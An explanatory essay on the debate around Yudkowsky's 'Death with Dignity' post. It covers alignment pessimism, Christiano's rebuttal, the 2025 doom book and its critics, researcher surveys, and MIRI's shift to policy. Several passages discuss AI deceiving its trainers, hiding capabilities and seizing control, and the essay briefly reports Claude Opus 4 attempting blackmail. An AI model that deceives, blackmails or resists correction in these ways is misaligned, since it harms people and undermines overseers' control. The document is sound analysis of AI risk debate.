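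This kind of hope does not require a more optimistic estimate of the odds. A good card player who knows they will probably lose still watches for the winning card until the game is over. Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky that people should keep living mentally in the real world, however sad it is, but thought they could do that without the word "dignity."

One of Ladish's readers noticed that the card player also avoids the expected-utility objection to log odds, because someone who only wants to win takes whichever gamble gives the best overall chance of winning.

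### Whether the slogan invites false hope

Staking everything on an improbable hope, which Yudkowsky had warned people against, makes sense for a card player, who knows what is in the deck and gains nothing by losing slowly. It is riskier for people working on alignment, who don't know what their outs are. Ladish saw this danger and wrote that they must find a real out before they can play to it. In practice, that could mean spending most of their time looking for alignment methods, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would allow more time. He told commenters that he knew of no outs himself and was working on things that an out might require.

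Joe Collman, commenting on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, thought the warning needed to be much stronger. People may mistake something for an out, and they may know of only a small share of the outs that exist. Collman proposed that anyone adopting the slogan first imagine someone screaming at them that they will never know all their outs, until they feel it in their bones.

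Suppose humanity has a 5 percent chance of survival, of which 1 percentage point comes from a route that a researcher can see and 4 come from routes nobody has thought of yet. The researcher finds a drastic plan that doubles the chance of success by the visible route but does enough damage to halve the chance of success by the others. Counting only the visible route, the researcher thinks the chance of survival has risen from 1 percent to 2, when the total has fallen from 5 percent to 4.

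Another commenter argued that if the advice amounts to learning more about the state of the game, people should say that and drop the slogan. Ladish replied that finding outs is hard but no different from the challenge of increasing dignity. He expected that in most futures where humanity wins, some people will have identified an out and played to it.

Others worried about many people following the slogan at once. One expected that a hundred people with no shared leadership, each playing to a different out, would work at cross-purposes. Collman argued that it is much easier to invent a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. Even if Ladish's essay encouraged most readers to do something useful, a few who decided that a dangerous plan was necessary could do more harm than the others did good.

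Ladish took the concern seriously but thought that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is not very reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

He conceded that dignity is the better word for discouraging unethical acts, though he was frustrated at having to add such a caveat. He compared it to advising people to stand up to bullies and then having to remind them not to murder the bullies. He thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans, and he feared that Yudkowsky's habit of explaining why every plan would fail made this worse.

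At least one later writer on the forum used "playing one's outs" in the sense critics had feared, to mean acting as if alignment were easy because everybody is doomed anyway if it is hard. The writer rejected this and recommended dying with dignity instead. Ladish's essay had explicitly ruled out that meaning, so Yudkowsky's warning doesn't apply to his argument, but people can easily repeat the slogan without the argument.

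### A mother in a vault

Later in April 2022, alignment researcher Alex Turner published an essay against using dignity points as motivation. He too assumed that humanity would probably fail. He thought people were responding to this as if they had discovered that they were characters in a tragedy, in which the fellowship breaks up and everyone is downcast until the end. He wrote that people do not live in a story and that no theorem about ideal agents requires a person with bad prospects to feel glum. He distinguished feelings from beliefs, regarded some feelings as more like actions, though harder to control, and saw no contradiction in feeling strong while expecting to lose.

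In Turner's main analogy, your mother is starving inside a locked vault. A professional installed the door, and you are not a burglar. Someone advises you not to get your hopes up about opening it, and to look instead for dignified plans, meaning ones that would work if the installer had made a mistake. Turner considered this a bad way to talk to yourself. He thought you could look for a way to get your mother out while remembering that you would probably fail, and he expected that search to produce better plans, including better dignified ones.

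Turner supported this with an older essay by Yudkowsky on the difference between trying and trying to try. Someone who only wants to have tried to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket and feel satisfied. People who aim only to maximise their chances with the resources available can easily persuade themselves that their first plan does so. Only someone who insists on the result will keep looking. Turner cited the essay because he thought the older attitude was healthy and the new one was not, rather than to catch Yudkowsky in a contradiction.

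*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* accepts the comparison with trying to try but prefers the new goal to false hope. Turner saw a danger in the partial success that defenders valued, because partial credit gives people permission to stop.

People have no such permission under Yudkowsky's definition of dignity. One commenter insisted that people earn dignity only by making survival more likely, not merely by trying, so someone who settles for the first plausible plan earns less than they could have. This would answer Turner's objection if people could measure how much dignity they had earned, but nobody can observe the true odds of survival. They have to judge their own work, and Turner expected them to judge it more strictly when they pictured a parent behind the door.

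His alternative also has risks. A commenter who had raised similar doubts about playing to one's outs warned that people eager to make an extraordinary effort can forget how little of the situation they see. Turner claimed only that dignity was an unwise goal for people like him, at least. He agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody can fight at full strength all the time, and urged people who felt driven by guilt to deal with the guilt before working harder.

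### The dispute over the word

Soares and Yudkowsky kept using the word "dignity" after April. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) reviewed other researchers' proposals and argued that most of them avoid the central difficulty. He saw dignity in attacking other real problems, and thought it would be undignified for the world to die because antitrust law had stopped AI companies from cooperating.

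On 12 July 2022, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Devin Kalish asked MIRI's staff not to make a habit of saying that an action raises our dignity, and to say instead that it raises the odds of success. Part of the reason was that the April post had harmed Kalish's mental health. Kalish also argued that dignity is the wrong target if aiming for it differs even minutely from aiming not to die, and that the word is unnecessary if the two never differ.

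Kalish used several imaginary worlds to show that dignity differs from the odds of survival. In one, a few people work hard on alignment, but their efforts turn out to be misguided and everybody dies. In another, a few people work equally hard in the right direction, and humanity almost survives. Kalish saw equal dignity in these two worlds, and more in a third where all of society took the problem seriously and still died. In ordinary speech, dignity depends largely on how people behave, so it can stay the same while the odds change a great deal.

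Kalish also argued that if humanity's options are so limited that failure is nearly certain, people can do little to change how much dignity they die with. This is true only of dignity in the ordinary sense. On Yudkowsky's scale, raising the chance of survival from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about ten bits of dignity, even though failure remains nearly certain.

In other exchanges, the ordinary meaning of the phrase obscured the one Yudkowsky intended. One reader of the original post argued that continuing work one truly believes is futile isn't particularly dignified, and that getting some other value out of the remaining time would be more so. This is a natural use of the word, but Yudkowsky's definition implies the reverse. Some readers of Ladish's essay suggested "die fighting with dignity" or "die with honor" instead. Another objected that any slogan of the form "dying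 with X" sounds as if the speaker has given up on not dying and is going through the motions.

Bensinger replied to Kalish with an apology for the distress and said he did not know whether such reports would persuade Soares or Yudkowsky that the term did more harm than good. He said the phrase might be very motivating for some people and very demotivating for others. If people kept using it, he suggested, somebody should explain how to set up a web browser to replace "dignity" with something more innocuous or silly.

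After Kalish allowed that the framing might be good overall, Bensinger said he was confident that many people should not use it regularly in their own thinking, but less sure that those who found it valuable should avoid mentioning it. Kalish replied that this depends on the purpose. It makes sense for people to use their favourite framing when explaining how they personally relate to the problem, but in outreach they should consider its effect on the audience. MIRI's leaders were often doing both at once, because thousands of people read what they wrote about their own state of mind.

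### Similar plans under different names

The two sides gave nearly the same practical advice. When asked what people should do, Bensinger recommended thinking about which surprises could make alignment easier and building teams that could take advantage of them. For example, a group like Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory, could be developed into one of the best in the world at running machine-learning experiments. Turner wanted people to list possible miracles by probability, work out what each would require, and train researchers accordingly. He also wanted more people to learn management so that organisations like Redwood could grow.

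Turner concluded that good plans for a probably doomed world look much like good plans for a hopeful one. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals often call for the same actions, such as gathering resources and building skills. AI safety researchers usually cite this idea to explain why an AI with almost any goal might seek power, but Turner applied it to people.

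Turner and Yudkowsky differed over what to tell newcomers. When a commenter asked how to enter the field so late, Yudkowsky said he had no advice at the moment because it wasn't clear to him what would make a difference. Turner would have told them that the situation was bleak and that they were individually unlikely to save the world, but would have advised them to master deep learning and practise reasoning well. He argued that a breakthrough might come later, and that it would be undignified not to have enough trained people to develop it.

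The remaining disagreement is about which phrase helps people keep working without fooling themselves. Both sides can be right about different people, and participants argued mostly from their own reactions. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him and somewhat confident that "playing to outs" helped him and people like him. He was not very confident that it should replace Yudkowsky's phrase in general.

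## Readers who doubted the estimate

Many readers thought the forecast was wrong or lacked support. Rob Bensinger pointed out in the comments that most people working full-time on alignment had a far lower p(doom) than Yudkowsky. The post's high vote count made this easy to miss. When a newcomer asked why everybody on LessWrong agreed that AI would wipe out humanity, Anna Salamon replied that they didn't, and that some people upvote whatever adds useful arguments to a conversation. A few readers did accept MIRI's estimate on trust.

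Yudkowsky's post put humanity's chance of survival at "0%" without giving an exact figure, and a reader called Raemon had no idea whether that meant something like 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. The highest and lowest of these are about 23 bits apart on Yudkowsky's scale. Bensinger said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion. One in 100,000 was much lower than Bensinger's own estimate, but not so low that he would suspect a misunderstanding.

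### Kosoy's reasons for hope

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose alignment research MIRI had funded for several years, explained in the comments why she was more optimistic. She thought researchers were making good progress on the theory of deep learning, the method used to train the large neural networks behind modern AI. Engineers can build networks that work without being able to explain why they perform well on new data. Kosoy expected that a pretty good theory would more likely than not exist within a decade. Such a theory might let developers predict which goals a given kind of training produces. Yudkowsky, by contrast, was very pessimistic about aligning anything that resembled deep learning.

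Her decade runs until 2032, and the evidence so far is mixed. The British government's AI Security Institute still describes a significant gap between how engineers usually train networks and the models theorists study. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* concedes that one line of research has made predictions that held up in practice, but still describes some older approaches as badly damaged by experiments.

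Kosoy also doubted that AI would transform the world soon, because she thought AGI would need qualitative elements that existing systems lacked. She thought developers might supply them quickly, or the field might enter another "AI winter", a period of little progress or funding. No winter has come since, and AI has advanced quickly, so this reason for hope has held up least well.

Her remaining reason was that she saw a concrete path to a mathematical theory of agents, meaning an account of how an ideal learner should form beliefs and choose actions. She thought MIRI had relied too much on logic and networks of cause and effect, and had mostly ignored learning theory. Yudkowsky disputed this, writing that MIRI had looked "under some street lights where the light was better" because it wanted to train people on problems where formal criteria would expose a wrong answer.

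Kosoy asked why MIRI had not moved on from the problems it was working on if they were only training. If MIRI had chosen them out of despair, she wondered why it had despaired so early. Mathematicians had often turned vague ideas into exact theories with little data, as they did with computation, information and games. These are good precedents for a theory of agents, though the people who developed information theory had no deadline. Another reader asked Yudkowsky for his opinion of Kosoy's own research programme and remarked that very few people could evaluate it. Most readers therefore could not tell how much hope it justified.

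Another commenter put the chance of success at about 30 percent but upvoted the post because they thought people need to share their beliefs openly to converge on the truth. A reader who expected "some fool" to build a mind that nobody could control asked where the 30 percent came from. The commenter answered that researchers might solve alignment in time and that an aligned AI could then protect people from unaligned ones, but didn't explain the 30 percent figure.

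### Which part of the estimate is so low

A commenter called Not Relevant asked Yudkowsky to split his forecast into three rough estimates: when AGI would arrive, whether researchers would by then have a method about 90 percent likely to work on a system slightly above human level, and whether governments and companies could get everybody to use it. Readers deciding how far to defer to Yudkowsky needed to know which of these contributed most to his pessimism. If he was pessimistic mainly because time was short, people might look for ways to gain time, including regulation. If he thought thousands of researchers would fail even with fifteen years, extra time would help much less.

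Suppose Yudkowsky gave a 90 percent probability to AGI within ten years and thought nobody could survive that. To keep the total chance of survival below 1 percent, he would also have to put humanity's chance of failure above 90 percent if AGI took longer. If he gave early AGI only a 50 percent probability, he would have to put that chance of failure above 98 percent.

Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky was more confident about the difficulty of alignment than about dates. He quoted an earlier dialogue in which Yudkowsky declined to name years, partly because he feared that any probabilities he stated would be "stupider" than his intuitions.

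A reader posting as Not Relevant already believed that alignment was hard, but argued that odds below 1 percent need a different kind of argument. By Not Relevant's count, fewer than 500 people had ever worked on the problem. Exceptional researchers are rare, so recruiting a hundred times as many people might find several more of them. A pessimist would have to show why that wouldn't help, for example because each discovery depends on the one before it. Within about a week, new evidence had persuaded Not Relevant that AGI was probably 5 to 15 years away. That made the problem more urgent, but it didn't show that recruiting more people wouldn't help.

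### The list of lethalities

Yudkowsky had already written down many of his reasons. One commenter had read a private draft and found it so informative that they would have given several months of their life to see it. On 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky published a version as *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He explains in the preamble that he had failed several times to write a well-organised case, because readers disagree about which objection he should answer first, so he settled for "a poorly organized list of individual rants".

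In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks only for an AI that doesn't kill everybody, not for proof that it is safe or for one that shares human values exactly. He thought the available techniques could not meet even that standard. As in the 2021 chat, he argued that good behaviour trained into a weak AI may not last once the AI is strong enough to kill its makers, who would get no second try. He added that developers can't read an AI's thoughts well enough to check its motives, and may not understand its plans well enough to check those either. He also thought that hardly anyone in the field was working on these difficulties.

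The list did not satisfy everyone who had asked for reasons. The commenter DPiepgrass gave up partway through, complaining that Yudkowsky made a few plausible but barely supported assertions and gave no complete model. DPiepgrass wanted to know why an imperfect attempt at alignment would lead to extinction under every likely design.

### Christiano's disagreements

Paul Christiano soon replied to the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which sets out 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He thought powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity, possibly in a sudden coup. He expected that once AI was having a large impact, it would make the world unrecognisable within years, or perhaps months. In 2019 he had given even odds that people would rise to such a challenge, but the response to COVID had made him less confident. Four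 of the disagreements largely explain why his estimate was still much lower.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must align the first dangerous system on the first try, but he thinks Yudkowsky confuses this with the claim, which Christiano rejects, that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. Researchers can already build small models of the expected failures, including AI systems that behave well only to deceive their trainers. If they solve deception in these systems, they can then study whatever problems it was hiding. But he also thinks companies can sell useful products without doing any of this, which makes the institutional problem much worse. Yudkowsky expects that a more intelligent system would deceive people in ways the weaker ones never revealed, so the main disagreement is about how well a remedy for deception in weak systems would work in strong ones.

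They also expect events to happen in a different order. In Yudkowsky's stories, an AI that can design microscopic machines and defeat humanity appears rather suddenly, sometimes after hiding its abilities. Christiano replies that training rewards impressive work, so it selects against systems that hold back. He argues that before developers have an AI this capable, they will have slightly less capable ones that help with research. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, he expects it to speed up alignment research greatly too. He concedes that this guarantees nothing, since AI systems may fail at alignment just as people have.

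Fast enough AI progress would also leave little time for the help to arrive. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a later summary of the pessimists' case, says that an AGI that can do science will probably far outperform people immediately or very soon.

The third dispute is about what an aligned AI would have to achieve. Yudkowsky thinks its makers must use it for a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. Christiano thought no single act had to be decisive, since aligned systems could do safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up resources that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. He also thought that small chances of success can add up. If humanity had five independent routes to safety, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 41 percent. The gain is much smaller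 if the routes all fail for the same reason, and Yudkowsky believes that many of them would.

Finally, Christiano denied that MIRI's failures show how hard alignment is. MIRI had looked for a formula for corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, and had not found one. Christiano thought MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve, so he learned little from this failure. Society had spent very little effort on alignment, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how difficult it was, which meant it could be very hard but nobody could be nearly certain of that.

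Christiano also asked Yudkowsky for predictions. He argued that if twenty years of experience supported Yudkowsky's intuitions, those intuitions should help him forecast better than people who lack them, and offered to compete with him on almost any question. Christiano mentioned two earlier forecasts that had gone badly: Yudkowsky had bet against the existence of the Higgs boson, which physicists later found, and had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Two misses are a small sample, but both bear on how research works, one of the subjects on which the two men disagree.

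Several researchers supported Christiano in the comments. One, who had debated Yudkowsky, suspected that Yudkowsky found his ideas so hard to explain because he did not understand them well enough to justify his confidence. Another had privately written a similar list of objections. Yudkowsky asked why it had been kept private, and wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's list had made alignment look easier, because it contained no new kind of obstacle.

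### Whether anyone can test the forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI's preferences will have no simple relation to what its makers trained it to do. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but nobody could have predicted from this that people would love ice cream. In the same way, they say, training would leave an AI with strange preferences, and once it was powerful enough it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

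Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables instead of evidence. They had a stake in the answer, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They wanted a theory that makes predictions about today's systems, so that people could check it before trusting it about later ones. They didn't ask for an example of a murderous superintelligence.

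Barnett and colleagues also rejected the comparison of AI training with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly, which they consider closer to the way a brain learns. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), by an alignment researcher who puts the chance of doom at about 5 percent, also compares deep learning to the way people acquire values. The comparison makes it more plausible that training can instil values, but the child in the example starts with a human brain, which a network lacks.

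In their online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares present the behaviour of real systems as signs of alien drives, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are human vices, and that such behaviour is rare, since millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever see it plot to kill everyone. One reader thought the argument over alien motives was beside the point, since a human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous as a superintelligence.

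The book's defence is that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI's motives, because developers trained it to act that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everybody. But people have long experience with coworkers and none with superintelligent AI. The objection is stronger against the book's use of examples. If friendly behaviour counts for almost nothing, the book needs to explain why bad behaviour counts for so much. One possible explanation is that developers train their systems not to blackmail people, so blackmail that persists despite the training is more informative than politeness the training produced.

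How much today's mostly friendly AI should lower someone's p(doom) depends on how likely such AI was under the pessimists' theory. Suppose somebody starts at 99 percent, or odds of 99 to 1, and believes that friendly AI was certain to appear at this stage if the optimists are right. If it was 90 percent likely under the pessimists' theory, seeing it lowers the odds only to 89 to 1. If it was just 30 percent likely, the odds fall to about 30 to 1, which is still a p(doom) of almost 97 percent. Friendly chatbots therefore can't refute the forecast by themselves, and the original 99 percent has to come from the theoretical argument.

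Commenters who defended the book said that a logical argument can be sound without experiments. They argued that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a more capable AI might think of it too, even if no current system can carry it out. They also complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. The logical argument is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it is easier to show by logic that a disaster could happen than that it almost certainly will.

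Barnett and colleagues also dispute the sharp line the book draws between an AI too weak to kill everyone and one strong enough to do it. They think many systems will fall in between. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful to switch off easily but can't take over the world. Developers made language models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding faults and correcting them, and the three critics expect this to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this approach to enslaving young dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grow. The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 doesn't settle the disagreement, because none of those models was powerful enough to test the book's claim.

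One commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 on questions about AI risk. Nobody could collect on a correct prediction of extinction, so a useful bet has to be about something that would happen earlier. In 2022, Christiano had asked Yudkowsky to forecast such earlier events.

### What other researchers estimated

The five MIRI estimates that Bensinger had collected, from 66 to 98 percent, came from a larger survey, reported in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). In May 2021, he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20 and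 30 percent, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent.

Bensinger had expected at least 80 percent of safety researchers at the main organisations to give the first kind of failure more than a 10 percent chance. Only 11 of the 19 who fitted his description did. Individual answers ranged from one person's figure of about 2 percent for both questions to another's 98 and 96 percent.

The highest and lowest of MIRI's five answers were almost five bits apart on Yudkowsky's scale. Bensinger had sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, so most of them either did not reply or did not name their employer. He later acknowledged that the people missing from the results might have been mostly optimists or mostly pessimists. A comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* suggests that alignment breakthroughs might surprise Soares less than they would surprise Yudkowsky, and says some of their colleagues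 are much more optimistic than Soares.

The wording of such questions matters. Some people told Bensinger they weren't sure whether to count a future that was wonderful but could have been far better. Another survey soon afterwards asked about any kind of existential catastrophe from AI. That should have produced higher answers, but the median was only 10 percent. Social pressure can also distort the numbers. One researcher noticed giving lower probabilities of early AGI when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting.

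In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that the questions in one large poll of AI researchers assume the doomers' point of view. He was one of about 20,000 researchers who received the poll, and he declined to take part. Half of those who answered put the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5 percent or more.

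Many people who work on alignment have given lower estimates of the risk than Yudkowsky's. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the expected loss from misaligned AI at about 10 percent, or more if AI came soon, and agreed that many people worried about the subject would give a higher figure. A risk near 10 percent is enough to justify drastic precautions, but it would put humanity high on Yudkowsky's success curve, far from the flat bottom for which he recommended "death with dignity."

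## Policy as an alternative, and MIRI's own turn to it

Readers could accept Yudkowsky's estimate that alignment had almost no chance of success and still draw a different conclusion. One commenter under the post argued that if alignment is going to fail, people should make sure that nobody builds AGI. The commenter thought policy had a better than even chance of working if people tried it seriously.

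The commenter also had a route to governments in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, two influential bloggers, read LessWrong. The economist Tyler Cowen reads them, and the journalist Malcolm Gladwell reads Cowen. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's case had stalled with the bloggers because it relied on an intuition they couldn't check or pass on. Someone would have to turn it into an argument that outsiders could evaluate before it could spread further.

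Yudkowsky had dismissed this hope in the post, writing that nobody would end up listening to the people who understood the danger, because more comforting voices would better suit whatever agenda mattered that week. He also argued that even if people did listen, the problem was not mainly political, since Facebook's lab would continue if DeepMind and Anthropic held back. That is a good reason not to rely on persuading companies one at a time, but a weaker objection to a law, which would bind Facebook too. The commenters therefore argued mostly about whether any law could bind everybody.

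### The argument over a ban

One reader agreed that Yudkowsky undervalued American federal policy but still expected a ban to be very hard, because it would have to stop every project that might succeed. Lawmakers would need a definition of AGI research that companies could not work around. Some governments would want to get AGI first for strategic reasons, and governments could verify each other's promises about software only through inspections so invasive that few would accept them.

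The proposer answered that large companies are few and easy to inspect, that they have a lot to lose by breaking the law, and that American arms-export rules already cover some software. The proposer thought most AI researchers would probably comply, since many are rich and respected, and that a ban would at least stop them from publishing. The proposer conceded that an agreement with China was impossible in 2022, when prominent people did not believe in the threat, but thought a widely accepted argument could change that.

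The main test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous or more contagious to study it. The US government suspended funding for this work for three years. According to one commenter, the virologist Ralph Baric feared that the suspension would end his research, but the National Institutes of Health ruled that his work did not officially count as gain-of-function research and kept funding it. The commenter considered gain-of-function research far easier to regulate than AI. Another commenter, ChristianKl, expected that if a government outlawed AGI, companies would use the same loophole by saying they were building "tool AI" and continuing their work.

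A third commenter blamed unequal motivation, citing the theory that COVID came from a laboratory leak. The commenter considered the theory at least plausible, but said the scientists with the most to lose worked hard to discredit it, while most of the public saw it as a minor issue. The commenter expected a similar fight if anyone seriously threatened the technology industry.

A more hopeful reader asked whether the pessimists had ever spoken to people who had led successful policy campaigns. The reader argued that the NIH was an old bureaucracy that disliked outside advice, and that AI had no equivalent. Officials kept asking what to do about AI, the reader said, and experts gave no answer or contradicted each other. The reader also thought that governments often adopt measures that experts support and voters barely notice, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as proof that ambitious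 institutions can exist.

That is a fair reply to the comparison with the NIH, but it makes success depend on agreement among experts, which did not exist. Agreement can also be slow to have an effect. The commenter johnlawrenceaspden observed that about fifty years passed between the discovery that cigarettes cause cancer and the bans on smoking. The commenter meant this as encouragement, since the tobacco industry had every advantage in lobbying and still lost. On Yudkowsky's view of how soon AGI would arrive, a victory after fifty years would come much too late.

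Vaniver, who had defended the post's framing, asked what the ban would say. If an office had to approve every program before anyone ran it, the whole industry would fight the requirement, and the office would struggle to hire people who could recognise AGI code. If the government instead punished offenders afterwards, it would mostly catch those who worked in public. The American road-safety regulator, for example, knew to warn the programmer George Hotz only because he was posting videos of his project. Companies could also move to another country. And a law against building AI that murders people would add little, because murder is already illegal and the danger comes from developers who believe their system is safe.

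### Fewer than twenty firms

The commenter Not Relevant agreed that simply announcing a ban on AGI would be incoherent, but thought AGI would be easier to regulate than the whole financial sector. If an AGI project cost more than a billion dollars and needed an unusual company culture, fewer than twenty Western firms might be capable of one. As direct competitors, they would have good reason to watch each other for cheating. Not Relevant also doubted that Britain or Canada would welcome companies fleeing regulation, because it would be hard to win political support for inviting in a technology that most experts think might kill everyone. This argument again assumes that the experts have been persuaded of the danger.

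Vaniver thought there was more hope the more expensive AGI turned out to be, and suggested regulating computing power. Companies would need the government's permission to use more than a set amount. Inspectors can measure computing power, whereas they would have to argue about whether a program counts as AGI. Vaniver noted that governments might get around such a rule by building secret supercomputers, and that volunteers might do so by pooling thousands of ordinary machines, as they do for the protein-research project Folding@home. Not Relevant had no solution for the pooled machines and thought governments would have to restrain themselves. Not Relevant also thought policy probably wouldn't help much if AGI could be built for less than $100 million.

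Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, compared regulating research, hardware and data. He thought limiting research alone had a serious weakness, because chips keep improving and people might eventually be able to build AGI in a basement. Governments could avoid this by stopping chip factories, which are few and hard to hide, from making more capable chips. He wanted someone to urgently work out which method governments could enforce at the lowest economic cost.

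Nobody in the thread derived the figure of better than even odds. A ban might require the United States to pass a strict law, the other major powers to join, and enforcement to hold for as long as necessary. Even if each step had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would have only a 51 percent chance. Yudkowsky's warning about multiplying hopeful assumptions applies to policy as much as to research. ChristianKl argued more modestly that policy was a long shot but reasonable to try when nothing else looked promising.

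Barten reported some results. His group was less than a year old and had funded itself until its first grant. It had hired a former journalist and member of parliament as a media strategist, and followed his or her advice on how explicitly to warn of extinction in six opinion articles, some co-written with academics. Leading Dutch newspapers had printed four of them. A prominent columnist at *NRC Handelsblad* had then treated the risk as real, and the group had met the chair of the parliamentary committee on digital affairs. This is early evidence against the claim that nobody would listen, but it comes from only one small country, and getting an article printed is much easier than getting a law passed.

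### MIRI puts policy first

MIRI adopted a version of the proposer's view within two years. It changed its priorities during 2023 and announced the change early in 2024. Its first priority was now an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, followed by public communication in support of that goal, and then research. Stewart (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, reported that Malo Bourgon had succeeded Nate Soares as chief executive, that Soares had become president, and that MIRI was starting a team to work on the technical side of regulation. In its communications strategy, MIRI described its aim as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide.

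A halt doesn't solve alignment, so MIRI also had to explain what people should do with the time. Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human minds first, perhaps by copying them into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. A commenter under the April 2022 post had similarly suggested using embryo selection or cloning to produce exceptional researchers while others delayed AI. One reader of MIRI's update objected that copying a mind was probably many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away. If so, the halt would have to last for generations, much longer than the 2022 commenters had tried to defend.

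If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later. A dissenting staff note in the update argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and company leaders would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. Many readers on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the change, but one feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and would mainly discourage people from doing technical research.

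By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) was unsure whether the funders of its alignment research would also fund its policy work. It noted that the new case was simpler to make: superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction if people built it before they were ready, and they were nowhere near ready.

The main product of the strategy was Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They wrote it to rally decision-makers and ordinary readers as well as to set out their technical argument. MIRI said that several members of the US Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, but acknowledged that it was not yet clear how much action would follow.

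In late 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It had spent about $7.1 million that year, expected to need about $8 million in 2026, and had $10 million in reserve. It wanted $16 million in reserve, enough for two years, so it set out to raise $6 million, including up to $1.6 million from a grant that matched donations. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of past results and their costs. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that MIRI tries many unusual projects that each have a small chance of success. Sabien counted the book as a clear win, and a research push in 2020 and 2021 as a good bet that had produced essentially nothing. Another critic thought an organisation that wanted to influence international policy should face much closer scrutiny, partly because Yudkowsky had indicated that his preferred measures might raise the risk of war.

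MIRI's researchers also answered some of the questions Vaniver had asked in 2022. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but let people keep using current, safe applications. Because the members would not trust each other, much of the proposal concerns verification. The draft gives governments specific terms to negotiate, but they would still have to want an agreement.

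### Whether the pessimism of 2022 led to the change

MIRI said it changed its strategy because it had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and because the public had pleasantly surprised it. To show how bad its leaders thought the situation was, it quoted Yudkowsky's remarks from the late 2021 chat. MIRI thus attributes the change partly to growing pessimism about research, which it presents as a trend that began before the April post and continued after it.

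The events of 2023 also contributed to MIRI's turn to policy. Pessimism alone can't explain it, because Yudkowsky was already extremely pessimistic in April 2022 and still dismissed politics. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some at MIRI had expected. In March, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, began to warn of the danger in public. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

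In the post, Yudkowsky had advised people to keep working in the world as it is, so that they could use unexpected good luck if it came. The public response was such luck, and MIRI reorganised itself to use it. But the response also contradicted his prediction that people would not listen.

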